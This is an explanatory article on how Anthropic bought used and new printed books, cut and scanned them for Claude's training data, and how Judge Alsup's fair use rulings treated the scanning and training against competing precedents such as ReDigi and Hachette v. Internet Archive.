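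The evidence is strongest for two sellers, the large second-hand dealers Better World Books in the United States and World of Books in Britain. According to Slashdot's summary of the Post, Anthropic bought books from them in batches of tens of thousands. A court exhibit titled "BWB Remaining Currently Available Consumer Inventory" also points to Better World Books, which is almost certainly what BWB stands for. The word "remaining" suggests that Anthropic or another buyer had already taken part of the stock, though the list doesn't prove a sale.

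Friedman adds two wholesalers that deal mainly in new books, Ingram and Baker & Taylor. Her account also draws on the Post's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation. In a January 2026 letter, Ingram told publishers that AI companies were increasingly buying physical books, possibly to scan them, and offered to stop knowingly selling a publisher's titles to such buyers for training. The letter, which Publishers Weekly printed in full, does not include any customers' names, but it shows that Ingram was willing to make such sales. Fortune (2026) reported that booksellers were still receiving unexplained bulk requests that summer.

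For other suppliers, the evidence shows only that Anthropic contacted them or considered buying from them. One exhibit is an email to Oceano, a Mexican bookseller, which suggests that Anthropic wanted books in Spanish as well as English. The sealing order does not show whether Oceano replied or sold anything. Accounts differ on the Strand, a well-known New York bookshop, and on public libraries. Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know that they were destroying millions of books* reports that the company spent heavily at both. Tech Brew's *Fahrenheit AI* (2026) reports only that Anthropic considered buying from them, including from libraries it described as "chronically underfunded". Both articles rely on the Post, and Tech Brew's wording is safer because a retelling could easily turn possible sources into actual sellers. Anthropic may well have received former library books anyway,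 because Better World Books gets much of its stock from libraries clearing their shelves.

### What the authors received

An author earns money from a printed book when it is first sold. In the contracts that Alsup examined for the class certification order, each writer, or a company the writer owned, gave a publisher the exclusive right to publish the book in return for royalties. A common starting royalty for an American hardback is 10 per cent of the cover price. At that rate, if Anthropic bought a new $28 hardback through a wholesaler, the author would earn about $2.80. Many contracts pay less on copies sold at a deep discount, as bulk orders often are. The author may also not receive this money at first, because the publisher keeps the royalties until they cover the advance it paid up front.

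When Anthropic bought a used copy, all the money went to the dealer. The author got nothing, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in a post about the settlement. The publisher got nothing either, because both had earned their share when somebody bought the book new, perhaps decades earlier, and the first sale rule let its owner resell it without asking or paying them.

Anthropic's purchases brought authors very little. Most of the copies were used, so they earned no royalties, and even the new ones would have earned a few dollars each, compared with the $2,500 that an author received under the HarperCollins deal. But the HarperCollins authors were selling permission to train on their work, whereas a royalty is the author's share of the price of one copy. Whether Anthropic also needed that permission was one of the main questions in the lawsuit.

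### What the books cost

The public figures allow only a rough estimate of the price per book. Tech Brew puts the cost of buying, scanning and destroying the books at tens of millions of dollars, while Newsroom Panama gives that figure for the purchases alone, over about a year. That could mean anything from $20 million to $90 million. The number of books is just as vague. Alsup wrote of millions, Friedman of possibly a million or more in English, and Anthropic asked a scanning company to handle between 500,000 and two million in six months.

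| Books bought | Cost per book if the total was $20 million | Cost per book if the total was $90 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $20 | $90 |
| 2 million | $10 | $45 |
| 5 million | $4 | $18 |

Because Alsup wrote "millions", the bottom two rows are more likely than the top one. That suggests a cost of roughly $10 to $20 a book, though it could be less than half or more than double that. If the spending total includes scanning, as Tech Brew's does, the books themselves cost less. They could plausibly have averaged a few dollars each, which is what common second-hand paperbacks sell for.

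The exact prices remain secret, but Martínez-Olguín unsealed rough figures for the most Anthropic was willing to pay for a book. These are good enough for a comparison with licensing. At $15 a book, a million books would cost $15 million, about one three-hundredth of the price of a million licences on HarperCollins's terms.

Anthropic's finance team planned to treat the books as a capital asset, which means spreading their cost over the years they would be useful. A company normally reports the full cost of supplies such as printer paper in the year it buys them. As an example with invented figures, if the books cost $30 million and had a useful life of five years, Anthropic would report a cost of $6 million a year.

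This accounting made sense even though Anthropic was about to cut up the books and throw them away, because it was paying for the text and intended to keep the digital files permanently. Martínez-Olguín explained that the term in the finance notes meant the books would be "kept forever and accounted for as such". The notes therefore supported the authors' argument that Anthropic was building a lasting library with uses beyond training any one model.

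## How a book was cut, scanned and turned into training text

Anthropic paid outside companies to turn its printed books into digital files. It kept the files permanently and copied some of them many times to train its models.

One of these companies was probably Datamation, a document-scanning business whose proposal for the work became an exhibit in the lawsuit. Judge Martínez-Olguín sealed the prices in it, but journalists have quoted enough of the rest to show how a single book would have been processed. The example here is Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, which Judge Alsup listed in his fair use order among the books that Anthropic bought and scanned. It assumes the copy was a 300-page paperback.

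### From the delivery to the recycling truck

The Korea Daily's *Anthropic Used Books* (2026) traced two shipments of used books to Datamation from the British branch of Better World Books, a second-hand dealer. They arrived in the United States in February and April 2026, the first through Rotterdam to Norfolk, Virginia. Together they weighed about 26.5 tonnes, which would be roughly 66,000 books at 400 grams each. The cargo descriptions mention only used books. The newspaper linked the shipments to Anthropic because Better World Books and Datamation had both worked for it, but Datamation could have had another customer by then.

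Anthropic made its own catalogue of the books it was acquiring. Alsup wrote in his class certification order that the company used ISBNs to identify books quickly. Parts of an ISBN identify the language or region, the publisher and the edition. On a recent paperback the ISBN is also in the barcode, so a worker can record it in a second. A book from before 1970 usually has no ISBN, so someone has to copy the details from the title page.

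The proposal specified a "hydraulic powered cutting machine" that would "neatly cut" the books, according to Landymore. Such a machine clamps the closed book and drives a blade through it a few millimetres from the spine, which removes the glue and leaves a stack of loose leaves, 150 for a 300-page book. Anthropic's contractors also trimmed the pages to size. Scanners feed straight-edged sheets more reliably, and leftover glue can make sheets stick together.

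The leaves then went through a sheet-fed scanner, which pulls in one at a time and photographs both sides. OCR software turned the page images into text. According to Alsup's fair use order, each book became a single PDF containing both. For paperbacks, the file also included the front and back covers. He mentioned no cover scans for hardbacks, probably because stiff boards do not fit through a sheet feeder. Under Datamation's proposal, a recycling company would then collect the paper.

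### How many scanners the work needed

Anthropic wanted "an experienced document scanning services vendor" to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months, according to Literary Hub. The Korea Daily instead reports that range as Datamation's claim about its own capacity. Literary Hub's version is more likely, because the words it quotes would complete a sentence in the proposal that begins "Anthropic is seeking", part of a passage that Martínez-Olguín unsealed in the sealing order. Either way, the range describes a plan and does not show how many books Datamation scanned.

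Over 182 days, the plan comes to between 2,700 and 11,000 books a day, or 0.8 to 3.3 million pages a day if each book has 300 pages.

Published accounts of the proposal do not identify the scanners, but ordinary office models give a good idea of the speed. The University of North Texas Libraries list a Fujitsu fi-4340C that they use for books they can take apart. This older machine captures up to 80 images a minute in black and white, so *The Feather Thief* would take just under four minutes. Ricoh rates a current model, the fi-8950, at 300 images a minute, which would cut the time to one minute.

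The table shows how many machines the plan would need if they ran for eight hours a day, seven days a week.

| Books in six months | Pages a day | Scanners at 80 images a minute | Scanners at 300 images a minute | Scanners at 300 images a minute, idle half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.8 million | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 million | 3.3 million | 86 | 23 | 46 |

The last column is the most realistic, because operators have to load paper, clear jams and check the images. Even 46 scanners would fit in one large room, and a second shift would halve the number needed. Moving the paper might well be harder than scanning it. At the top rate, 4.4 tonnes of books would arrive every day and nearly as much waste paper would leave. The two shipments from Britain would have kept such an operation busy for six to 24 days.

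### Why Anthropic cut the books

Cutting saves money mainly because nobody has to turn the pages. To scan a book intact, a person or a robot has to turn about 150 leaves without tearing them and hold each pair of facing pages still for the camera.

The cheaper machines for scanning bound books need a person to turn the pages. Scantastik's *BookTEK 5 V2 Archive Automatic Book Scanner* lists one for $27,990, with a cradle that supports the book and a motor that lowers a V-shaped sheet of glass onto the pages. Robots that turn pages cost far more. IEEE Spectrum put the price of the ScanRobot, from the Austrian company Treventus Mechatronics, at $125,000. It opens the book only 60 degrees, holds the pages with gentle suction, moves a pair of glass prisms between them and turns each page with a jet of air. Primasoft's *ScanRobot 2.0 MDS* (2023), a brochure for a later version, recommends that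 version even for books from the 14th century.

Such a robot scans at most about 2,500 pages an hour, so *The Feather Thief* would take seven minutes at that speed. Scanning two million books in six months on the same eight-hour day would take 165 robots, costing more than $20 million in total. The same job would take 23 of the faster sheet-fed scanners running at their rated speed. These would cost $1.15 million in total even at $50,000 each, which is more than scanners of this class normally cost.

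Labour costs differ too. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and takes six seconds to scan each pair of facing pages. Scanning a 300-page book without cutting it would then take 15 minutes and cost $5 in wages. If cutting, trimming and loading the same book takes four minutes, the wages come to $1.33. These times and the wage are assumptions, but a saving of that size would amount to more than $7 million over two million books. Commercial scanning firms also charge according to the method. Storetec's *Book Scanning Benefits* lists whether the firm may guillotine the spines among the factors that affect the price.

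The price Anthropic paid for each scan remains secret. Wages of a dollar or two per book would fit easily within the rough estimate of $10 to $20 for both buying and scanning a book, but the contractor also had to pay for machines, rent and checking, and make a profit.

Anthropic could have recovered some of the extra cost of careful scanning by reselling the books. But a common used paperback brings in little after storage and postage, and the company had probably paid only a few dollars for it. Google had a stronger reason to photograph bound books, because it borrowed its copies from libraries and had to return them. Destroying the originals also turned out to help Anthropic in court.

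### What disappeared with the paper

The loss is small for a recent paperback like *The Feather Thief*, because many other copies exist. Only the features unique to that copy disappear. The cutter removes the binding and a strip of the inner margin, along with anything a reader wrote there. Notes elsewhere on the page can survive in the scanned image, but faint pencil may vanish in a black-and-white scan. OCR software may also skip or garble handwriting, so a note that is legible in the image may never reach the training text.

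A book's watermarks, fibres and stitching can help a historian work out when and where a printer made it, or expose a forgery. A page image records little of this. The loss matters far more for an eighteenth-century pamphlet than for a mass-market novel, so how serious it is depends on which books Anthropic bought.

Throwing away the paper also means that a scanning mistake can't be fixed by rescanning the original. If a scanner pulls in two leaves together, it misses the two pages that face each other. Production scanners have sensors to catch this, but the top rate in the plan works out to 1.65 million leaves a day, so one undetected failure in every 100,000 leaves would still cause about 16 such gaps daily. Anthropic could buy another copy of a common book to replace a faulty scan, but it would first have to notice the fault.

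### OCR errors

OCR software finds the lines of print in a page image and identifies the characters in them. Clean modern type is easy to recognize, but stains, faded ink, unusual fonts and print showing through from the other side of the page make it harder. Typical mistakes come from similar shapes, such as "rn" and "m", which can turn "modern" into "modem".

Even a small error rate per letter can leave many wrong words in a book. If the software reads 99 per cent of letters correctly and its errors are independent, it gets a five-letter word right about 95 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of five). In a book of 77,000 words, the length implied by Anthropic's assumptions, nearly 3,800 words would then contain an error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the number falls to about 380. No accuracy figure for Anthropic's scans is public, but good software reading a clean paperback should come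 closer to 99.9 per cent than to 99, and may do better.

The errors affect training because the model learns to predict them. Scattered errors probably do little harm. "The" appears correctly so often that an occasional "tbe" hardly changes the model's predictions, though the misspelling wastes some computing and may break into more tokens. Consistent errors are worse because the model can learn them as real patterns. For example, if the software drops "fi" whenever a certain font prints it as a single joined character, "find" repeatedly becomes "nd" in the training text.

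Mistakes that produce plausible text are also hard to filter out. A spell-checker will flag "tbe" but accept "modem" for "modern", and it can't detect that a date should be 1857 instead of 1851. Mathematics is especially vulnerable. When the software flattens an exponent, "x²" becomes "x2", making a correct equation false. If maths and science books do improve a model's coding, as the authors' lawyers argued, some of the books most useful for training were also among the hardest to convert accurately.

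Because Anthropic kept the page images, it can run better OCR software on them later. It could not do this with Books3, the first pirated collection, because that contained only extracted text. Rerunning OCR can correct errors such as "modem" for "modern", but it can't recover a missing page or pencil marks that the scanner never captured.

### Storage in the central library

Anthropic stored the finished PDFs with the pirated files in what it called a "research library" or "generalized data area". According to Alsup's fair use order, Tom Turvey, who ran the buying, testified that the library would give the company a large amount of information to use in research. Anthropic planned to keep every file forever, reasoning in an internal document that there was "no compelling reason to delete a book", even one it did not use for training.

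The low cost of storage helps to explain this attitude. If each page image takes up 100 kilobytes, *The Feather Thief* takes up 30 megabytes, and two million books of that length take up 60 terabytes, which would fit on three large hard drives, not counting backups. If each printed book is two centimetres thick, the same two million would need about 40 kilometres of shelving. Keeping the scans cost Anthropic almost nothing, but if it had deleted one and a researcher later wanted it, the company would have had to buy the book again.

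### Choosing books for a model

Anthropic trained Claude on only part of the library. Engineers checked the catalogue, and sometimes the books themselves, for language, subject and whether the author was famous. They then copied the sets they thought best for training and revised those choices over time. Notes from a meeting about acquiring content, which Martínez-Olguín partly unsealed in her sealing order, give some idea of the categories, which include consumer non-fiction, textbooks and religion.

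Alsup found that two different subsets of the scanned books went into the data mixes for two models, and that each was "just a fraction" of the total. In a footnote to his fair use order, he also cited the authors' expert, Ben Zhao, for at least three selections from the scanned books, so there may have been more than two.

*重生之我在Anthropic 做耗材* (2026), a satirical account on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 narrated by a paperback, goes further, stating in its summary that Anthropic chose only a small part of the scans for training and archived most of them. This may be right, but Alsup did not say how large each subset was or how much the two overlapped. His findings also stop in mid-2025, and Anthropic could have used many more of the scans since then. Some scans may have been left out of a model's training because contractors finished them after its data mix was fixed.

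Two million scanned books, at about 100,000 tokens each, would supply 200 billion tokens. That is a fifth of the one trillion tokens that Anthropic used as its example when estimating what training text was worth. A model trained without most of the books would get proportionally fewer tokens from them.

### Removing duplicates

The library held at least five copies of *The Feather Thief*, four of them pirated and at least one a scan. Training on more than one of them would have made Claude more likely to memorise the book. Alsup quoted the remark that models memorise "A LOT, like A LOT" from an internal document on removing duplicates.

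Matching ISBNs will find two copies of the same edition, but it will miss a hardback and a paperback of the same book because they have different numbers. Comparing the text can match them. Alsup described the method, called hashing, in his class certification order. Software runs a piece of text through a formula that produces a short code, and identical pieces always produce the same code. Comparing codes is much faster than comparing whole books.

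A single code for the whole book would be useless here, because one misread letter would change it. The software can instead divide each book into many short pieces and count how many of their codes match. If the pieces are five words long and the OCR software has read 95 per cent of words correctly, about 77 per cent of the pieces in the scan will match those in a clean e-book. Two unrelated books would share very few pieces, so the software can recognise the duplicate if the engineers set the threshold low enough. If they set it at 90 per cent, the software would treat the scan as a new book.

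The same methods had other uses. Outside parties sometimes asked Anthropic to remove particular collections of books, and it could do this only if it knew which files they were. The company also wanted to compare Claude's output with known books so that it could block passages the model had reproduced.

### Cleaning, tokens and repeated copying

Once engineers had selected a book, they made a working copy and cleaned it. According to the fair use order, this meant removing small amounts of low-value or repeated text, such as headers, footers and page numbers. OCR software reads a page from top to bottom, so without cleaning, a sentence that runs over a page break might come out as "the curator opened the 46 THE FEATHER THIEF drawer". A model trained on this would learn to predict book titles and numbers in the middle of sentences. But cleaning software can't simply delete every number that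 appears alone on a line, because some may be chapter numbers or parts of tables.

Anthropic then converted the cleaned text into tokens, using its own dictionary. Alsup wrote that Anthropic also reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study". Doing this to the whole training text would be odd, because a model that never saw "studying" could not learn when to use it. Developers normally keep the ending, so "studying" might become two tokens, "study" and "ing". Alsup may have been describing that split, or a step that Anthropic used only to analyse or compare texts.

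By this stage *The Feather Thief* existed as a PDF in the library, a working copy, a cleaned copy and a list of about 100,000 numbers, called tokens. During training, the software repeatedly copies stretches of tokens from storage into the memory of the machines doing the calculations, and does so again whenever the model goes back over the same book. Anthropic conceded that it would be impractical even to estimate how many times it had copied each work.

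## Why the court allowed the scanning of bought books

Anthropic owned the printed books it bought, but it had no permission to copy them, and scanning made copies. It therefore needed a fair use defence, which Judge Alsup accepted in his order of 23 June 2025. He held that Anthropic could replace a bought print copy with a digital one because it destroyed the print copy and did not share the file with anyone else.

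The judge ruled on the scanning separately from whether Anthropic could train Claude on the text, which he also decided in the company's favour. He allowed the scans for a narrower reason than the one Anthropic had offered, and critics say his reasoning encourages companies to destroy books.

### The four factors

Under Section 107 of the Copyright Act, judges weigh four factors together, so a use can be fair even if one factor counts against it.

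| Factor | What the judge considers | Alsup's finding on the scanned copies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Whether the use is commercial, and whether it is transformative, with a different purpose or character from the original's | Strongly for fair use |
| Nature of the work | Whether the work is creative or factual, published or unpublished | Slightly against |
| Amount used | How much the user copied, and whether the purpose reasonably required it | For |
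| Effect on the market | Whether the copying takes sales or licence fees that the law reserves to the copyright owner | Neutral |

Summary judgment required Alsup to read disputed facts in the authors' favour. He therefore assumed that Anthropic benefited from the scanning and that the authors could have charged the company more for digital copies than for print if the law had forbidden it to scan. He still ruled for Anthropic on the scanning, so on his reasoning the authors would have gained nothing by proving either point at a trial.

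### Why scanning counted as a separate use

Anthropic told the court that it had copied the books only to train language models. On that view, scanning was an early step in training, and the same justification covered both. The authors replied that Anthropic had first built a library and then trained models on parts of it. They also argued that changing a book from print to digital infringed their copyright and needed its own justification.

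Alsup agreed with the authors that he had to judge these uses separately. He relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about an Andy Warhol portrait of the musician Prince. That decision requires courts to examine each use of a work and to judge it by what the user did, regardless of intent. Because Anthropic kept books even when it did not train on them, Alsup concluded that building the library was a separate use.

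Anthropic's reason was also too broad. If a company could copy any book it might later use to train a model, it could copy pirated books too, as Anthropic argued. Alsup's reason depended on Anthropic having bought the books, so it did not cover the company's pirated library, which he found was not fair use. It did cover scanned books that were never used in a model, which would have been hard to justify as copying for training.

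### From the purchase to the scan

Alsup's argument starts from the fact that Anthropic bought its print copies, in his words, "fair and square". Under the first sale rule in Section 109(a) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a lawful copy can sell or otherwise dispose of it without asking the copyright owner, so Anthropic could send the paper for recycling. It could also have kept the printed books in its library for all the ordinary uses.

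But first sale does not permit scanning. It limits the copyright owner's control over distribution but not over copying, as the appeals judge Pierre Leval explained in *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018). Someone who buys a novel may resell it but may not photocopy it and sell the photocopies. So Alsup still had to find that the scan was fair use, and he went through the main rights that the Copyright Act reserves to the copyright owner.

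On the right to make copies, Alsup observed that Anthropic had made one copy and destroyed another, an "unusual situation" in which one entirely replaced the other. On the right to make derivative works, such as translations, abridgements and film versions, he reasoned that a scan creates no new work because it adds and removes nothing. He contrasted this with *Mirage Editions*, a 1988 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that a company had made derivative works by cutting pictures out of a bought art book and mounting them on ceramic tiles. On the right to distribute copies, Alsup saw no evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold a scan outside the company.

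Scanning saved Anthropic space and made the books searchable. Alsup regarded bulk as a property of the paper and searching as a way to get information about a book, neither of which is part of what the author created. A scan of *The Feather Thief* contains the same words as the paperback but takes up no shelf space. Alsup therefore treated each digital copy as if it were the print copy in Anthropic's library. Any further copy the company made from it, such as one to train a model, needed a separate justification.

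### The earlier cases

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, scientific publishers successfully sued an oil company whose researchers had photocopied journal articles for their own files. But Leval, then the trial judge, remarked in 1992 that copying a bought article onto microfilm to save space might be a persuasive transformative use. The appeals court added that the first factor might have tilted towards Texaco if reducing bulk had been a dominant purpose. Alsup treated Anthropic's PDFs much like the microfilm. Texaco had made paper photocopies, however, so neither court had to rule on microfilm.

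In its 1984 Betamax decision, *Sony v. Universal City Studios*, the Supreme Court allowed viewers to tape television programmes to watch later. Alsup stressed the court's expectation that most viewers would not pass their tapes on. He used *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) as an example of copying that went too far. Napster let users share copies with strangers by the million, though its defenders described it as a way for people to move their own music somewhere more convenient.

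Alsup thought Anthropic's scanning was "even more clearly transformative" than the copying in *Texaco*, *Sony* and the litigation over Google's book-scanning, because it left the number of copies unchanged, while the copying in those cases added at least one. This is an odd way to use the word, since a transformative use normally has a different purpose from the original's, and a scanned book in a company library serves much the same purpose as a printed one. The number of copies is more relevant to whether the author lost a sale.

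Alsup answered the authors' point about price with *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013). In that case, the Supreme Court allowed Supap Kirtsaeng, a student from Thailand, to resell textbooks in the United States that his family and friends had bought more cheaply in Thailand. The Court wrote that copyright includes no right to "divide markets" or charge different buyers different prices for the same book. Alsup concluded that authors have no right to a higher price for a digital copy. But Kirtsaeng resold books the publisher had printed and made no copies, so his case does not show that a buyer may make a digital copy to avoid paying for one.

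In Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), the site's founder, Mike Masnick, welcomed Alsup's answer on price. He also questioned whether Anthropic should have needed fair use for books it had bought, since a person who reads a used book and learns from it needs no such defence. He acknowledged that Anthropic, unlike such a reader, had to copy the books first.

### The other three factors

The nature of the books counted slightly against Anthropic. Even the non-fiction contained expressive writing, and Alsup accepted the authors' evidence that the company had chosen their books because of that writing.

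Copying a whole work usually counts against fair use as well. But the third fair use factor depends on how much copying the purpose required, and a library that replaces a printed book with a digital one needs every page. Alsup added that there was no excess copying because Anthropic had destroyed the printed original.

The effect on the market was harder to judge. Alsup assumed that if Anthropic had been unable to buy used print copies, it would have bought new digital copies directly from the authors. Lost sales would normally weigh heavily against fair use. He decided that these did not, because they came from converting the books to another format, which in his view copyright owners have no exclusive right to do.

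The authors also argued that digital files are easier to leak than paper. Alsup found "no inkling" in the evidence that Anthropic meant to redistribute its library or could not protect it from outsiders. The authors could sue over any copies that did leak. Yet when he discussed the pirated files, he wrote that the library lacked internal controls on access and that hundreds of engineers could copy from it. This doesn't contradict his finding about outsiders, since it concerns staff. But Anthropic's security was evidently looser than that of Google and the university libraries, which he praised for going to great lengths to protect their copies.

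The ruling did not cover every copy. Alsup did not decide whether staff could copy library books for purposes other than training, because there was too little evidence and Anthropic had "dodged discovery" on the point. He also did not consider any copies the scanning contractors made, because neither side had raised them. If a contractor had kept its own set of scans, there would have been two digital copies of each book Anthropic bought.

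### Did Anthropic scan the books to save space?

Alsup wrote that Anthropic copied every purchased book "in order to save storage space and to enable searchability". But Anthropic had told him that it scanned the books because training required it. The company is unlikely to have bought millions of used paperbacks to keep them on shelves, so saving space was at most a side effect. That weakens the comparison with microfilm, because the appeals court in *Texaco* had said that saving space might help a fair use defense if it was the dominant purpose.

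The case for Alsup's description is that each scan replaced a printed book in a permanent library, whether or not Anthropic trained on it. Engineers searched that library, but mostly for training material. A judge who gave more weight to that purpose would have to decide whether training could justify the scan, the broader argument Alsup avoided.

### What if Anthropic had kept the paper?

Alsup mentioned the destruction of the books under the first and third factors. In his overall conclusion, he gave as his reasons that Anthropic had destroyed the print copy and had not redistributed the digital one. An article excerpted in beSpacific's *Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models* states that the scanning was fair use "only because" Anthropic had bought the books, destroyed them and kept the files internal. Alsup did not go that far. He did not need to decide what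 would happen if one of those facts changed, and the likely answer depends on what the company did with the paper copies.

Anthropic would have had a weaker but still reasonable defence if it had scanned the books intact and stored them in a warehouse. It would have had two copies of each book after paying for one, and it could not have claimed to be saving space. But it could still have argued that scanning made the books searchable, and nobody else would have gained a free book. The viewers in *Sony* also ended up with an extra copy, and the Supreme Court ruled that their copying was fair use.

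Reselling the books would have been much riskier. The first-sale doctrine allows a company to resell a printed book, but the scan would then no longer have replaced the printed copy. A company that bought a paperback for $5, scanned it without cutting it and resold it for $4 would have a permanent copy for $1, leaving aside the cost of scanning. Ten companies could resell the same paperback in turn and each keep a scan, while the author earned one royalty. Alsup's one-for-one argument would fail, and the effect on the market would probably count against the companies. Giving the books to a school would raise the same problem, although a judge might be more sympathetic.

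A developer might also avoid the question by not keeping a library. Alsup discussed *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which a games company bought Sega cartridges and copied their code only to learn how to make compatible games. The Ninth Circuit allowed those intermediate copies. A developer that bought books, scanned them only to train a model and then deleted the scans could argue that its copying was similar, whether or not it kept the printed copies. Anthropic would have struggled to argue this because it planned to keep every file forever.

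### Does the ruling reward destroying books?

Keith Kupferschmid, chief executive of the Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents copyright owners, writes in *AI Developers' Trail of Book Destruction* (2026) that many other AI developers have followed Anthropic's example since the ruling. He argues that the law contains no general "destroy the original copy" loophole.

The law firm Ropes & Gray described destructive scanning as a key consideration in the court's decision and advised AI developers to keep clear records of the "destruction of originals". A company that follows this advice has a reason to destroy the books it scans and to keep proof that it did.

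The ruling cannot explain why Anthropic chose to cut up books, because the company was already doing so in 2024, before the ruling. Cutting was also the cheaper method. The ruling makes little difference to a company that has removed the spines, because loose pages are worth almost nothing. It matters most to a company willing to pay for careful scanning, which would spend more and end up with intact books but a weaker legal defence. If that company then shredded the books to be safe, the ruling would have caused their destruction.

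Kupferschmid also wants judges to count the destruction against a company, because copyright exists to make society better informed. The authors had complained about copying, and Alsup did not consider this argument. It would be hard to win for a common paperback because, as Kupferschmid accepts, the owner may legally throw the book away. Congress has given painters and sculptors a limited right to prevent the destruction of their work, but it excluded books. The argument would be stronger for a book that survives in only a few copies.

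### Two cases that point the other way

In *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, accuses Alsup of overlooking two decisions on format changes. Both came from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, and Alsup cited neither.

In *Capitol Records v. ReDigi*, Judge Leval ruled against a website where people could resell songs they had bought from iTunes. ReDigi's software sent each song to the company's server in blocks of about 4,000 bytes and deleted each block from the seller's computer as it went. ReDigi compared this to a train leaving one station for another, because the whole song never existed in two places at once. Leval ruled that ReDigi had still made a new copy, since the song ended up stored on a different machine. He wrote that a court could not ignore the law merely because the copier tried to cancel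 out the copying by destroying the original.

That defeats any argument that a replacement is not a copy, but the copying could still be fair use. Leval rejected ReDigi's fair use defence because its resales competed with the record companies, and a second-hand file sounds as good as a new one. In a footnote, he wrote that copying a user's music solely to store it on ReDigi's server "would likely be fair use". Anthropic's scans are closer to this storage than to the resales, so Kupferschmid goes too far when he says the decision makes clear that replacing a copy and destroying the original is not fair use. But Leval did not need the footnote to reach his decision, and it concerned people storing their own songs. *ReDigi and the Path Forward for Digital Exhaustion*, a commentary on the decision, calls the path that the ruling leaves for later litigants "neither wide nor clearly demarcated".

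The other decision is harder to reconcile with Alsup's. The Internet Archive, a non-profit, scanned printed books and lent the digital copies for free. Except for a few months in 2020, it lent no more digital copies of a book at a time than there were printed copies in its own storage or in partner libraries. Many of its books came from Better World Books, a dealer that also supplied Anthropic, and a partner organisation stored the printed copies in shipping containers after they were scanned. Four publishers sued over 127 titles and won.

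In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that changing a work's medium is derivative, not transformative. It cited the *Texaco* appeal to support the point that digitising a text merely changes the physical object that holds it. Alsup had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from *Texaco*. The Second Circuit also gave no weight to the one-to-one ratio, and its fair use analysis quoted Leval's sentence about destroying originals.

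The Internet Archive lost largely because it gave the public whole books to read. Its 5.9 million users borrowed about 70,000 books a day, in competition with the e-books that publishers license to libraries. Anthropic did not share its scans with the public, so their effect on the market is very different. But if a judge applied the Second Circuit's view of digitising to Anthropic, Alsup's reason for finding the scans transformative would fail. The digital sales that Alsup assumed the authors had lost could also count against Anthropic under the market factor, because the Second Circuit considers harm to sales of a book in any format.

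Neither decision bound Alsup, because federal trial courts in California follow the Ninth Circuit. Kupferschmid argues that Alsup also departed from Ninth Circuit decisions, including *Napster* and *Disney v. VidAngel*. VidAngel bought films on disc, copied them and streamed them to customers without the scenes they might find offensive. Alsup discussed *Napster* but not *VidAngel*, which is a gap in his opinion. A later judge could still distinguish both cases from Anthropic's, because Napster and VidAngel helped copies or streams reach the public and Anthropic did not.

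### What the authors conceded and whom the ruling binds

The authors made Alsup's task easier by telling the court that they were suing over unauthorised copying and were not claiming that Anthropic had infringed their right to make derivative works. Alsup still gave his view that a scan is not a derivative work, but he quoted the Copyright Act's list of examples without its closing phrase, which covers any other form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted". The Second Circuit has quoted that phrase in full and treats turning a novel into an e-book as a standard example of a derivative work. Authors who bring this claim in a later case will therefore raise a question that Alsup did not have to decide.

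The Authors Guild also objected that writers sell print, electronic and audio rights separately, and it was confident that an appeals court would reverse the ruling. The case settled before any appeals court reviewed it. A district court's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district, although they may follow it if they find it persuasive. Another judge may have to consider the question afresh in *Kwon v. Anthropic*, a later suit that also covers the scanning.

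The argument over Alsup's decision has also reached New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI. In a brief supporting them, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that OpenAI's side is wrong to rely on the decision. The brief is mainly about training. But Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case, has to follow the Second Circuit, which ruled against the Internet Archive. A company defending the scanning of bought books in his court would first have to explain why that ruling did not apply to it.

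## Whether buying a book gives a right to train AI on it

Buying a book does not by itself give anyone a right to train AI on it. Anthropic's purchases meant only that it had acquired its printed books lawfully. Judge Alsup allowed the training because he found that teaching a language model to write is a transformative use of a book, and he applied that reasoning to text from both pirated files and scans.

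His view may not last. Two days after his order, another judge in the same court decided a similar case in Meta's favour but wrote that AI companies will often need permission to train on books. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's work.

### Owning a copy and owning the copyright

Section 202 of the Copyright Act separates ownership of a copyright from ownership of any object that contains the work. Someone who buys *The Herd*, a thriller by Andrea Bartz, owns the paper but not the right to copy the words.

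Anthropic therefore needed a fair use defence for the training as well as for the scanning, even though it had bought the printed books. If Alsup had found that training was not fair use, the company would have infringed the copyright in every protected book it bought and trained on.

### Why Alsup allowed the training

In his fair use order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Alsup first considered the purpose of the copies. The copies in a training set are used to adjust a model's parameters so that it can answer new prompts with new text, whereas a thriller is for people to read. Alsup called this use "spectacularly" transformative.

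The authors argued that training a model was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup replied that no author can charge for learning as such. A reader may have to pay to get a book, but making her pay again each time she rereads it, remembers it or draws on it in her own writing would be "unthinkable".

They also argued that Anthropic's models had memorised the creative parts of their books. Alsup accepted this for the purposes of the ruling, and even assumed that a finished model could reproduce books almost word for word. But Claude had not given the public those passages. Copyright also does not cover the general techniques of good writing, so a person may read all the modern classics, memorise them and write in a blend of their styles.

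The authors' last argument was that computers should not be allowed to do everything people do. They cited an early ruling against Ross Intelligence, which later lost on appeal. Alsup answered that Ross's tool found existing court opinions and did not generate any text. He thought a program that generated new legal text would be a better comparison, and he cited *White v. West* (2014) as finding fair use on "facts much like those". That comparison is a stretch, because the case involved two legal publishers that had put a lawyer's briefs into searchable databases, and no software generated text.

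Two of the other three factors also favoured Anthropic, and only the creative nature of the books counted against it. Anthropic had copied whole books, but Alsup thought the amount that reached the public mattered more, and the authors did not claim that any had. He also accepted that a model needs so much text that even a small share of books in the mix would mean using hundreds of thousands of them. On the market factor, he rejected the authors' claims about competing books and lost licence fees.

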